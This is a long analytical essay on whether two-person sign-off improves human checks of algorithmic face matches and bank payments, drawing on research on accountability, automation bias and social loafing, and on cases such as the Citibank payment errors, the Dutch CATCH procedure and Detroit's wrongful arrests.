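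In the bottom row of the table, the second inspector reduces misses but adds false alarms, while the second face verifier reduces false matches but adds misses. The aircraft rule suits cases where a miss is the worse mistake, and the AI Act's rule suits cases where acting on a false match is worse. Evidence that a second reader finds more tumours or cracks therefore doesn't show that a second verifier makes face searches better overall.

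A payment check can look like either kind, because requiring both people to approve means that one objection is enough to stop the payment.

### Working in front of others

Supporters think that a second verifier can catch errors the first misses, and that the arrangement also makes each verifier check more carefully. One possible reason is social facilitation, the tendency to do some tasks better in the presence of other people. Norman Triplett, an early investigator, observed that cyclists rode faster when competing against others than when riding alone. Robert Zajonc later proposed that the presence of others arouses people, which helps them with well-practised tasks but hinders them with complex ones.

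Zajonc's theory supports a second verifier more strongly in banking than in face searches. Comparing two account numbers is simple and familiar to an experienced clerk, but comparing the faces of two strangers is hard. The theory implies that an officer who is new to the work might do it worse with a colleague watching.

It may also matter whether the colleague can judge the work. In a 1968 experiment by Nickolas Cottrell and colleagues, people did no better on well-learned tasks with two blindfolded people present than when working alone. If the benefit comes from expecting to be evaluated, a second name in a log will do little to raise scrutiny unless somebody compares the two verdicts and asks about the differences.

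### Answering to a colleague

In psychology, accountability means expecting to justify one's views or decisions to someone. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested its effects on 325 people, who gave their opinions on four controversial issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed their answers were confidential, while others expected to defend them to another participant. The researchers told some of this second group that the other participant was liberal, told others that the participant was conservative, and gave the rest no description. Some people in the study wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, and the rest did so afterwards.

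The researchers then scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1, for seeing one side of the issue, to 7, for weighing complicated trade-offs. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those accountable to someone of unknown views averaged 2.05, against 1.56 for those accountable to nobody. Those who knew the other participant's politics scored only 1.66 or 1.76, and they shifted their stated opinions towards what that person would like to hear. Accountability made thinking simpler among people who had already committed themselves to an opinion. Those accountable to someone of unknown views scored 1.39, against 1.64 for those accountable to nobody, apparently because they were defending what they had said.

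An officer checking a face match is best placed to scrutinise it when they know that a colleague will judge the same match but don't know what the colleague thinks. An officer who can see that the sergeant has already confirmed the match knows which answer the sergeant wants. An officer who clicks "confirm" before writing down any reasons may just be defending the click, so software should probably ask for the reasons first.

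The comparison is limited because the researchers measured how people thought about capital punishment, a question with no correct answer they could check opinions against. An officer can think about a face in a complex way and still misidentify it.

Philip Tetlock, who also reviewed the wider research with Jennifer Lerner in 1999, told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they said or did before. A rushed colleague who approves everything is unlikely to be such an audience.

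### Accountability and automation bias

Face verifiers also see a machine's suggestion. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which students did simulated flight tasks, some of them with a computer aid that told them what to do. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that their other instruments were always right. The aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

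That is an error rate of 65%, far above the 10% in the example. If face verifiers erred as often, one would let through 588 of the 900 false matches, and two working independently would still let through 384. The flight task was quite different, and the students had several things to do at once, so 65% is not an estimate for police work. But the calculation shows how much the value of a second verifier depends on how well each one catches the software's errors.

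In a laboratory experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, participants showed less automation bias when the researchers made them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is probably the most direct experimental support for the view that people check a machine more carefully when they have to answer to somebody.

Professional pilots responded differently when Mosier, Skitka and Heers had them fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. Even if feeling accountable does improve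 checking, a police force can require a second signature much more easily than it can make officers feel responsible.

Expecting to justify their decisions can at least slow people down. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people worked with an AI agent on a resource-management task, and the half who expected to explain their strategy took more time. They also shared more resources with the agent, so people can take more care without becoming more suspicious of the machine.

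Screen design can also discourage verifiers from correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. If an officer can confirm a match with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, both verifiers will have the same reason to confirm.

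### Two assumptions

The figure of nine false matches holds only if each verifier still rejects 90% of the false matches when a colleague is also checking. Accountability could raise that share, and social loafing could lower it. Sah and Stiglitz state that they ignored incentives, so their formulas cannot show which effect is stronger.

It also assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely than usual to confirm a false match when the first has done so. The South Wales alerts give reason to doubt this, because many of the false alerts for women came from only two people on the watchlist. Their features were so generic that the software kept matching them to people in the crowd, and such faces could easily fool both officers. If the officers always made the same mistakes, 90 false matches would get through, just as with one verifier.

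## The case that two verifiers rely on each other

Critics of two-person rules doubt that two verifiers will each work as hard as a person checking alone. Each knows about the other, and so has a reason to leave the careful checking to a colleague. In the earlier example, the police act on nine false matches instead of 90 if both verifiers work as hard as they would alone.

### Guards who know about each other

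After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that the extra guards could make the sites less secure. He was questioning a habit borrowed from engineering, where redundancy means adding spare parts so that a machine keeps working when one fails. For example, a car with two separate brake circuits can still stop if one fails.

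Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints passages in which Sagan gives three reasons redundancy can go wrong. An added part can destroy the others, as when one of an aircraft's engines catches fire. People who feel safer may take bigger risks. And people, unlike duplicate brake circuits, may do less of a job when they know that others are doing it too, which Sagan calls "social shirking".

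The risk that an extra person will defeat the other safeguards is greater at nuclear sites than in payments or face searches. Each new guard is one more person who might let an attacker in, whereas a second approver makes it harder for a dishonest clerk to cheat. In all three settings, people can shirk because they expect someone else to check.

### Why checking can seem pointless

Psychologists usually call shirking "social loafing", and Steven Karau and Kipling Williams proposed the best-known explanation in 1993. As Cymek, Jahn and Manzey summarise it in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, people put effort into a shared task only to the degree that they expect their effort to help bring about something they value. They have a reason to try harder only if doing so improves their own work, the better work changes the group's result, and the result matters to them, perhaps through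 pride, praise or the avoidance of blame.

When two people check the same decision, each can easily feel that their own effort is unnecessary, since one careful person is often enough to find a mistake. Their effort can also easily go unnoticed in an audit log. Cymek and her colleagues are among the researchers who have measured this kind of loafing in the laboratory.

Suppose two officers, A and then B, must each confirm a face match. A's care changes the outcome only if the match is false and B would have confirmed it. If A believes that B catches 80% of false matches, she expects her own effort to make no difference to what the police do in four out of five of those cases. With a queue waiting, she has a reason to check less carefully.

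B, in turn, has reason to rely on A. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 matches are false, and that A rejects 80 of these and confirms all the true ones. B then receives 920 matches, of which only 20, or one in 46, are false. If he confirms them all without looking, he will be right about 98% of the time. He also learns from long runs of correct matches that A is reliable, which gives him even less reason to look.

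Either officer's assumption could be harmless if the other were working normally. But a false match can get through when A relies on B to look and B relies on A to have looked already. The log then contains two names, and each officer can say that the other approved it too.

The same theory also suggests that loafing should be weak when carelessness is likely to be noticed. A has a reason to be careful if B's rejection would expose her mistake to their sergeant, and B has one if the force regularly inserts false matches to see who catches them. Karau and Williams found less loafing in studies where others could evaluate each person's contribution. Being noticed therefore matters in both the argument for accountability and the argument from loafing. They differ on whether a second signature, by itself, makes anyone's effort more noticeable.

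### How much effort a pair can afford to lose

Loafing makes a second verifier less useful, but for two people to do worse than one it has to be severe. Let p be the share of errors that one person catches when working alone, and q the share that each of two people catches when they work as a pair. If their misses are independent, an error gets past both with probability (1 − q)². The pair does better than the single person if this is less than 1 − p, which means that

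q > 1 − √(1 − p).

For p = 0.80, q must exceed about 0.55. Each person's catch rate can therefore fall by nearly a third before the pair loses its whole advantage. The margin depends on how good the single person was:

| One person alone catches | Each of two must catch more than | Fall that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 41% |
| 80% | 55% | 31% |
| 90% | 68% | 24% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

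Someone who catches 99% of errors misses so few that two checkers who are each slightly careless can together miss more. The proportion by which each checker's catch rate can fall before the pair does worse than one careful checker approaches one half for poor checkers but never exceeds it. The formula also assumes that the two verifiers miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, each has to catch more than the table shows.

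The two verifiers may not slacken equally. The pair does better than one person if (1 − a)(1 − b) < 1 − p, where p is the share of errors one person catches alone, a is the share A catches, and b is the share B catches of those A misses. If A still catches 80%, B neither raises nor lowers the total by approving everything unread, and if he catches even one in ten of the remaining errors, the total rises to 82%. The pair can do worse than one person only if A becomes less careful. If she catches only 70% because she expects B to check after her, B must catch a third of what she misses just to restore the original 80%.

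This makes the first verifier's behaviour more important than the usual complaint about rubber stamps implies.

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models how much people slacken when they weigh the effort of checking against the penalty for failure. Each member of a team looks for an error independently, and if they all miss it, they all receive the same penalty. In this model, each person's chance of missing the error always rises as the team grows. Whether the team as a whole does better depends on how the burden of checking rises as people take more care.

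Whether a second checker helps depends on how much effort it takes a checker to halve their own rate of misses, and then to halve it again. Cheng expresses this condition as an elasticity. If every halving takes the same effort, the extra shirking exactly cancels the benefit of the second person. Someone who would catch 80% alone drops to 55% in a pair, and the pair catches 80%. If each halving takes twice the effort of the one before, each person drops only to 66% and the pair catches 88%. If later halvings take less effort than earlier ones, the pair catches less than one person working alone.

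The assumption that checking takes increasing effort as it gets more thorough seems more realistic in most cases. A glance will catch an extra zero on a small invoice, while telling two similar faces apart may take several minutes. But Cheng gives every member the same penalty however large the team is. If two people each bear half of it, the 80% in the equal-effort case falls to 60%, and the 88% falls to 81%. An organisation that lets its verifiers share the blame may therefore lose most of the benefit of the second one.

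### Claims that go further

Sagan's own numbers support having two people. According to Cymek and colleagues, he calculated that if each added person lowered everyone's reliability by about 15%, crews of two or three would still do better than one person, and only larger crews would do worse. A person who catches 80% of errors alone would catch 68% after a 15% drop, and two such people would together catch 90%. Without loafing they would catch 96%, so loafing removes six of the 16 percentage points gained by adding a second person.

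Larger crews stop fewer intruders because the loss repeats with each added guard. Suppose that every added guard lowers each guard's chance of stopping an intruder by 15 percentage points, starting from 80%. Two guards stop 88% of intruders, three stop slightly fewer, four stop 82% and five stop 67%. This is a good argument against requiring a fifth signature but hardly one against a second, since two guards still stop more intruders than one.

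In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Don Norman, a cognitive scientist known for his work on design, drew a broader conclusion from Sagan's article. He discussed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft. Norman suspected that nobody noticed the error partly because there were so many reviewers, and wrote that with fewer people "the chance of catching problems increases".

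This is hard to accept as a general rule, because 100 independent reviewers would each need to catch only 1.6% of errors to match one person who catches 80%. The group would do worse only if loafing were nearly total. More likely, the reviewers were not independent, or few of the hundred ever looked at the switches. In either case, Norman's remedy of using fewer people would not have helped much.

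Sagan's article also drew criticism from specialists in risk. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested its three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guard force whose managers hire whenever security seems too low. Shirking alone made the extra guards less efficient. Hiring more guards lowered security only when the simulation included attackers who infiltrated the force, and shirking then made the fall worse. The result depends on Ghaffarzadegan's choice of equations, because there was little real data on guards to fit them to. But it agrees with the arithmetic above, since ordinary shirking reduces the benefit of extra people well before it makes adding them harmful.

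Ghaffarzadegan also reports two objections. Yellman thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Apostolakis doubted that additional guards counted as redundancy, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone. Apostolakis's objection has some force for nuclear sites, where stopping a group of attackers may take several people. It has less force for a payment or a face match, which either verifier could check alone.

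### Citibank's $894 million

Two mistakes at Citibank are often blamed on careless checkers. In such cases, it helps to ask whether each person would have caught the error by working alone and trying hard. If so, they may have relied on each other. Otherwise, more effort from the same people would have achieved little.

In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. By mistake, it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the principal, which was not yet due.

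Judge Jesse Furman, who heard the lenders' case in New York, explained in his February 2021 ruling that the bank's software could make the interest payment only if staff entered the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Staff then had to divert the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. Under what Citibank called a six-eye procedure, one person entered the payment, another checked it, and a senior manager gave final approval.

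Staff had to enter the internal account in three separate fields to divert the principal. The maker, the checker and the manager all believed that one field was enough. The maker filled in only that field, and the other two approved the entry, which looked correct to them. The manager noted in his approval that the principal was going to the internal account.

By the test above, this was mainly a shared misunderstanding. Even if the manager had studied the screen for an hour, he would still have seen the one entry he thought necessary. If three people each caught 80% of errors independently, only one error in 125 would get past all of them, but three people who misunderstand the software in the same way provide closer to the protection of one.

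Reliance may still have contributed. The bank's manual listed all three fields, and someone solely responsible for keeping the $894 million in the bank might have opened it. Each of the three people could instead be reassured that two colleagues agreed. The judge's findings don't show that they were thinking this way, and he didn't need to find out, because the lawsuit was about whether the lenders could keep the money.

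Furman held that the lenders could keep the roughly $500 million they had refused to return, but the appeal court reversed this in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). According to Mayer Brown (2022), Citibank's law firm, the judges called the first result a "huge windfall" and held that such an unusual transfer should have put the lenders on notice of a mistake. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reports that the bank had settled with all ten lenders by December 2022. Citibank avoided the worst of the loss, but only after more than two years of litigation.

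### Citibank's $81 trillion

The second mistake was much larger, but the money never left the bank. In April 2024, Citibank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, draws on an internal account and people familiar with the events.

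A sanctions filter stopped four payments totalling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. Its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on this screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the error and approved the transaction for processing the next morning.

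This case looks more like inattention. A shared belief about the transaction explains the Revlon payment but can't explain this error, because nobody at Citibank thought that a customer in Brazil should receive more than twice the annual output of the United States. Anyone who read the amount and understood it would have stopped. The second official may have assumed that a colleague had at least typed the number correctly.

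However, both of them may have misread an unfamiliar screen. Zeros are easy to ignore on a form that always starts with a row of them. The reporting doesn't cover how long the second official looked or how the amount appeared to a checker. The incident shows that a second look can miss an absurd mistake. To blame the presence of a colleague, we would also need to know what each employee would have done alone, which wasn't reported.

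A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit had posted, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. This employee was looking at different information from the first two, and a third person checking the backup screen might have missed the zeros as well. Citi said its controls would also have stopped any money from leaving the bank, and that it was working to replace manual processes with automated ones.

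Both cases became known because the checks failed. The Irish Times reports that Citi had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before, which former regulators and bank risk managers considered unusual for a US bank. But there are no public figures on how many wrong payments second approvers stopped, so nobody can tell from these failures whether Citi's checkers caught 50% of errors or 99.9%.

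### When the second signature becomes an excuse

Organisations can rely on a second verifier too, by accepting a worse system because someone will check its output. Ben Green makes this argument about human oversight in general in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 such policies and concluded that most evidence contradicted their assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they give a false sense of security and make flawed systems seem fit to use.

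One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The state's supreme court was concerned about the program's errors and biases, but allowed judges to consult it when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. Green objects that judges often depart from such scores in punitive and racially biased ways, so their discretion could not resolve the court's concerns. The court had little evidence that a judge's oversight would make COMPAS good enough to use if it was not good enough on its own.

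Green also argues that oversight shifts blame to the staff at the end of the process. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man because of a false face match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green considers the companies that sold the system and the department that chose to use it more responsible than the investigators.

Green wrote about human oversight in general, not two-person rules, but dual sign-off could make both problems worse. Two signatures look more rigorous than one, and they provide a second junior employee to blame. A city council might, for example, approve a face-recognition system that produces 900 false alerts a year because it expects two officers to each reject 90% of the false alerts they review, letting only nine through. If the officers rely on each other and each rejects only 60%, 144 get through, more than the 90 that a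 single careful officer would have missed. The council might have refused the system if it had known this.

Sagan describes something similar in the *Challenger* disaster. The rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets came in pairs, with one as a backup for the other. The night before the launch in January 1986, managers at the company that made the boosters wanted to postpone because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal, but the cold had weakened both seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan put more weight on NASA's rules and engineering culture, under which staff accepted known risks unless someone could prove them extreme. Sagan replied that this did not explain why the managers failed to press for a delay, which he attributed to their faith in the backup.

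Defenders of dual sign-off can answer that most of Green's evidence concerns people with wide discretion. A judge who overrules a risk score can keep someone in jail whose score favored release. Under the AI Act's rule, a verifier who wrongly overrides the system can cause a missed match, which is a real harm, but cannot add a false match.

Green's claim that oversight makes bad systems acceptable also depends partly on what governments would have done without it. Some would have rejected the system, and others would have used it with nobody checking. The 41 policies show how officials justify their decisions, but not how many governments belong in each group. A second verifier may even discourage governments from buying poor software, since every false match that one officer confirms takes up another officer's time.

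Green does not want to abandon human oversight. He accepts that better design could improve it, for example by having people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Under his proposal, an agency must first justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public must then be able to review and approve the case before the system goes into use. A two-person rule is compatible with this proposal, but the council would have to test how many false matches its officers caught when working in pairs before it relied on the figure of nine.

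## The case that the design of the check decides: police face searches

Both arguments about the second verifier depend on conditions. Accountability improves thinking when people don't know what their colleague believes, and loafing should fade when somebody notices careless work. Supporters of a third view think these conditions matter much more than the number of verifiers. They think the result depends on whether each verifier works without knowing the other's judgment, is individually accountable, and has the time and authority to say no.

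Some supporters of this view study redundancy. Engineers know that a backup helps little if the same thing can break both parts, as the cold did with *Challenger*'s two seals. Engdahl's conditions for dual control in banks apply similar thinking to people. The psychologist Itiel Dror, a forensic reformer, has long argued that examiners should see only the information they need for a comparison and should not know what result a detective or colleague expects.

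The legal scholar Johann Laux makes a related case in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He starts from evidence that human overseers are unreliable, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. Democracies build institutions to limit the damage when officeholders are unwise or dishonest, and Laux proposes six principles for treating AI overseers the same way. He also distinguishes oversight that forms part of a decision from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards. The AI Act's two verifiers, even careless ones, are part of the decision because nobody may act without them.

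Supporters of this view can defend it after any failure by blaming bad design. The view is more useful if they say in advance which features should matter and then look at real procedures. The Dutch and Detroit police both require several people to approve a face match, but they have organised the work very differently.

### How the Dutch police check a match

The Dutch system, CATCH, compares a picture of an unknown person with photographs of suspects and convicted people. The Dutch police's guide to face comparison, *Vakbijlage Gelaatsvergelijking* (Politie, 2024), describes the procedure in detail.

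Suppose detectives send in the still from the shop's camera. One or two experts first decide whether the picture is good enough. An expert then loads it, corrects the position of the eyes if the software has misplaced them, and starts the search. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, even if the right man is not in the database. The expert goes through the list and tries to exclude each face. The expert sees only the pictures and their reference numbers, not names, birth dates or arrest records.

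If one face remains, the two pictures go to two other experts. According to the Algorithm Register's *CATCH (Central Automatic TeChnology for Recognition of Persons)*, a Dutch government page, these two do not know which case they are working on, who the other expert is or what the other has found. Each expert first marks the features of the two faces on a form, for example as matching, different or impossible to see, and then chooses a conclusion and gives reasons for it. This order should make it harder to click "confirm" and look for reasons afterwards.

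In the Dutch procedure, if the first expert finds nobody on the list, a second expert repeats the search without using the first one's results. Two other people must both confirm any candidate that either expert finds. The procedure therefore guards against both missed matches and false ones. The AI Act does not require a second search, because its rule applies only when someone wants to act on a match.

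If the searchers and experts are as accurate as the verifiers in the earlier example, who accept 90% of true matches and 10% of false ones, at least one of the two searchers will pick out the man's photograph 99% of the time when it is on the list. Both comparing experts will confirm it in 81% of those cases, so the police will identify him 80% of the time, compared with 73% without the repeat search. With the repeat search, an innocent lookalike on the list would get through about twice in 1,000 searches instead of once. These figures again assume independent mistakes.

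The blinding is also incomplete. Neither of the comparing experts knows what the other has concluded, but both know that they receive a pair of pictures only when somebody has already suggested a match, so they may start out expecting a resemblance. The suggestion may come from the first expert, a tip or a police officer who thought he recognised the man.

The police have a written rule for disagreements. Each expert chooses among five conclusions:

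- strong signs that the faces belong to different people
- some signs that they belong to the same person
- strong signs that they belong to the same person
- no way to tell
- a picture too poor to use

When the two experts' conclusions are close, the more cautious one stands. If one finds "strong signs" of a match and the other "some signs", the result is "some signs". If one finds "some signs" and the other "no way to tell", the result is "no way to tell". When the conclusions are far apart, a manager or lead specialist checks whether anybody broke the procedure. If so, two new experts start again. Otherwise, the more cautious conclusion stands.

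If one expert sees strong signs that the men are different and the other sees some signs that they are the same, the police record "no way to tell" without any review. This is odd, because the police could probably learn a good deal from a case in which the two experts lean in opposite directions.

### What the Dutch figures show

The police publish yearly counts for searches in Dutch investigations. Politie's *CATCH Jaarcijfers 2021* gives the figures for 2020 and 2021, and its *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2023* gives those for 2022 and 2023. *Meer gezichten herkend van onbekende verdachten*, an article in the Dutch trade magazine Security Management, gives the police figures for 2024.

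| Year | Suitable images | Recognised | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 843 | 112 | 13% |
| 2021 | 913 | 104 | 11% |
| 2022 | 631 | 130 | 21% |
| 2023 | 1,033 | 424 | 41% |
| 2024 | 884 | 499 | 56% |

Security Management attributes the rise to a new algorithm that the police introduced at the end of 2023. That may explain the rise in 2024, but the share had already doubled the year before. The database also shrank during 2023, from about 1.6 million people (Politie, *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2022*) to about 869,000. Detectives may have sent in better pictures, or the experts may have become more willing to recognise someone, but the counts can't distinguish between the two.

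Searches for foreign police forces offer a rough check on the experts, since a person wanted abroad is less likely to be in a Dutch database. From 2021 to 2023, the experts recognised somebody in 15 of 368 suitable foreign images. The software produces a list of faces every time, so the procedure must have rejected every face on the other 353 lists, and the Dutch experts evidently reject candidates often.

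The Dutch police's yearly sheets on face searches do not report how often the two comparing experts disagreed, so readers cannot tell how much the second expert adds. Having a second expert changes the outcome whenever one would confirm a match and the other would not. If they disagree about one pair in five, the second makes a large difference, but if they disagree about one in 500, either the first is nearly always right or both make the same mistakes. The police keep every expert's form, so they could calculate the rate without new research.

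Dutch members of parliament Kathmann, Lahlah and colleagues (2024) asked in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* how many people the police arrest or question each year because of a false match. The justice minister replied with the number of recognitions. Asked about margins of error, he pointed to outside tests of the software and to the several experts who independently make the final judgement. Green warned that officials do this, offering human oversight as an answer to a question about accuracy. The Dutch oversight may be excellent, but the minister gave parliament no figure by which to judge it.

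### Three signatures in Detroit

In 2018 someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Police took a blurry still from the shop's video, and face recognition software matched it to an expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. Detectives put Williams's picture in a photo line-up, and a security contractor picked it out. The contractor had not been in the shop and had only watched the same video, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a page by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams. Police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for thirty hours.

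The software and the contractor relied on the same poor footage. The contractor's agreement with the software would have counted as a check, but it added almost no new information.

In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all*, Detroit police say that after the incident they created a policy requiring "three independent sign offs" before investigators could use a match. The timing is unclear, because a letter from the ACLU of Maryland to the Maryland State Police dates Detroit's face recognition directive to September 2019, after the theft but four months before the arrest. Either way, the department had a policy by February 2023, when its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. She spent ten hours in jail.

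According to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Woodruff's lawsuit, the woman in the video was looking to the side, and her hat hid her forehead and eyebrows. The search returned 73 candidates from a database of arrest photographs, and the picture of Woodruff was from 2019. At least 72 of the candidates had to be the wrong person, and all 73 were wrong if the carjacker was not in the database.

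If staff followed the policy, three people approved the lead that named Woodruff without catching the error in the face comparison. The detective didn't arrest Woodruff on that lead alone, but first put her photograph in a line-up with five others. The victim of the carjacking chose it, a second error that the line-up made likely.

### Why the line-up repeated the mistake

A line-up is supposed to test a suspicion that rests on other evidence. If police suspect a man because he owns the right car, and the witness picks his face from six, the two pieces of evidence support each other. But if they suspect him because his face resembles the culprit's, a witness who picks him may only be noticing the same resemblance.

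Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that a lead is right half the time, and that a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other people in the line-up do, the witness picks him 5% of the time. A suspect the witness picks is then 92% likely to be guilty. But if software chose the innocent suspect from millions of photographs because he resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him 40% of the time. A suspect the witness picks is then only 60% likely to be guilty, compared with 50% before the line-up.

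The other photographs in a line-up can make a mistaken identification more likely. Officers usually choose them to resemble the suspect, so when the suspect is an innocent lookalike, the other photographs tend to look less like the real culprit than the suspect does. After Woodruff's arrest became public, Detroit's police chief acknowledged that going straight from a face match to a line-up could taint the result.

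Both stages failed, and a better second examiner could have prevented only the first failure. After the wrong name left the intelligence unit, the detective had a single lead and could not see the other 72 faces. According to the ACLU, she realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody. Woodruff was visibly pregnant, and nobody in the video was. An examiner comparing two old pictures of faces could not have seen that she was pregnant.

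The courts have not required police to treat such evidence as a single check. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the suit against the detective (Associated Press, *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, 2025). She found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown the detective lacked probable cause, the legal threshold for an arrest. The lawyer planned to appeal.

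### The rules Detroit adopted in 2024

Williams's lawsuit ended in a settlement that changed the Detroit police's rules. The settlement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce it for four years. Detroit police may now use face recognition only for serious violent crimes and some home invasions. An examiner who finds a lead must corroborate it with at least one other examiner and a supervisor, and all three must sign. Before an arrest, the investigator also needs written approval from two commanding officers.

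That makes five people, but the new rules on evidence and line-ups probably matter more than the headcount. The police may no longer arrest anyone on a face match and a line-up alone. They also need independent evidence, and a supervisor must confirm that it exists before a line-up takes place. The line-up may not include a picture that came from face recognition. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, which would have excluded the contractor in Williams's case. If these rules had applied in 2023, the detective would have needed other evidence connecting Woodruff to the carjacking.

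Detroit also requires blind line-ups, in which the officer who shows the photographs doesn't know which one is the suspect and so can't give the witness a hint. But the search rules do not require the second examiner to work blind. A colleague whose job is to "corroborate" a lead presumably knows which face the first examiner chose, and the examiners' form also lists the crime and the supposed role of the person in the picture. A Dutch expert would know neither the case nor the colleague's conclusion.

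On the other hand, the Detroit report sent to detectives must list defects in the picture, the age of the matching photograph and how many other photographs of the same person are in the database. That information could have helped the detective in Woodruff's case to doubt the lead. The police must also report each week how many searches they ran and how many produced leads. These figures do not include how often a second examiner refused to sign, so Detroit's oversight board faces the same difficulty as the Dutch parliament.

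Detroit changed so many rules at once that a fall in wrongful arrests would not show which change worked. Restricting searches to serious crimes, for example, would by itself reduce the number of mistakes.

### Arrests that became public in 2025 and 2026

Wrongful arrests have continued elsewhere. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July for Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, lists seven other cases that became public in 2025 and 2026, including arrests in New York, Phoenix and Orlando. In one of the seven cases, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man, held for nearly three months over a stolen car. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

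The complaint alleges that in each of these cases a line-up or another visual identification confirmed the false match before the arrest. More than half of the 15 known American cases involved a line-up built around the match. So several people often agreed on the wrong face, but the list does not record how many examiners compared the pictures or whether any of them worked blind. These cases are good evidence against counting a line-up built around the match as a second check, but little evidence about how well two separate examiners would do.

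Dillon's case, as his lawyers describe it, also shows how two organisations can rely on each other. The sheriff's office had access to the search system and passed results to a smaller police department in Jacksonville Beach. The system's training materials left the decision about a match to the user who received it. The investigating officer there allegedly treated the result as nearly certain, although Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and a check of number-plate cameras had not placed his vehicles in the county. The witness who chose him from a line-up had not seen the crime. The local rules called face matches "strictly investigative leads" but did not specify a supervisor's review or what further evidence an officer needed.

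### Two people with different views of the suspect

British police have used live cameras with a two-person check that gives each checker different information. In South Wales, the operator compared pictures on a screen, and officers in the street then assessed the person directly. The officers could see the person's height, build and age, and ask for a name.

The officers taking this second look know that both the software and a colleague have found a match, so the check is not blind. It can still catch errors that a blind comparison of the same two pictures would miss, as happened when the detective first saw Woodruff. But officers may ignore the extra information, as those who held Thompson in London appear to have done with his identity documents. If the check happens only after police have stopped someone, it also cannot prevent the stop.

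### Design choices and their costs

Blinding the second verifier takes extra time. Reviewing the 180 confirmed matches from the earlier example takes 15 hours at five minutes each, but the second verifier knows that a colleague said yes to every one. A force could hide the first verdict by mixing in 180 matches that the first verifier rejected, which would double the work to 30 hours. The force would also learn something about missed matches, since nobody otherwise looks at the rejected ones again. A small force may struggle to find enough experts, given that the Dutch procedure uses at least three people for each confirmed match from a search.

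Individual feedback tells each verifier which of their own verdicts were wrong, and tells managers who needs training or rest. But in real cases the right answer may never be known. A conviction may seem to prove that a match was right, but the match may have helped to produce the conviction, and if a verifier rejects a guilty man, the mistake goes unnoticed. Feedback limited to false matches that became scandals would teach verifiers to reject every doubtful match. Laboratory experiments can test whether feedback and blinding make people more careful, because the researchers know the right answers.

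Police can also get known answers by planting test cases, which are pairs of similar faces that belong to different people. In the loafing example, adding 80 of these pairs to the second officer's queue would raise the share of false matches from one in 46 to one in ten, and an officer who confirmed everything would fail all 80 tests.

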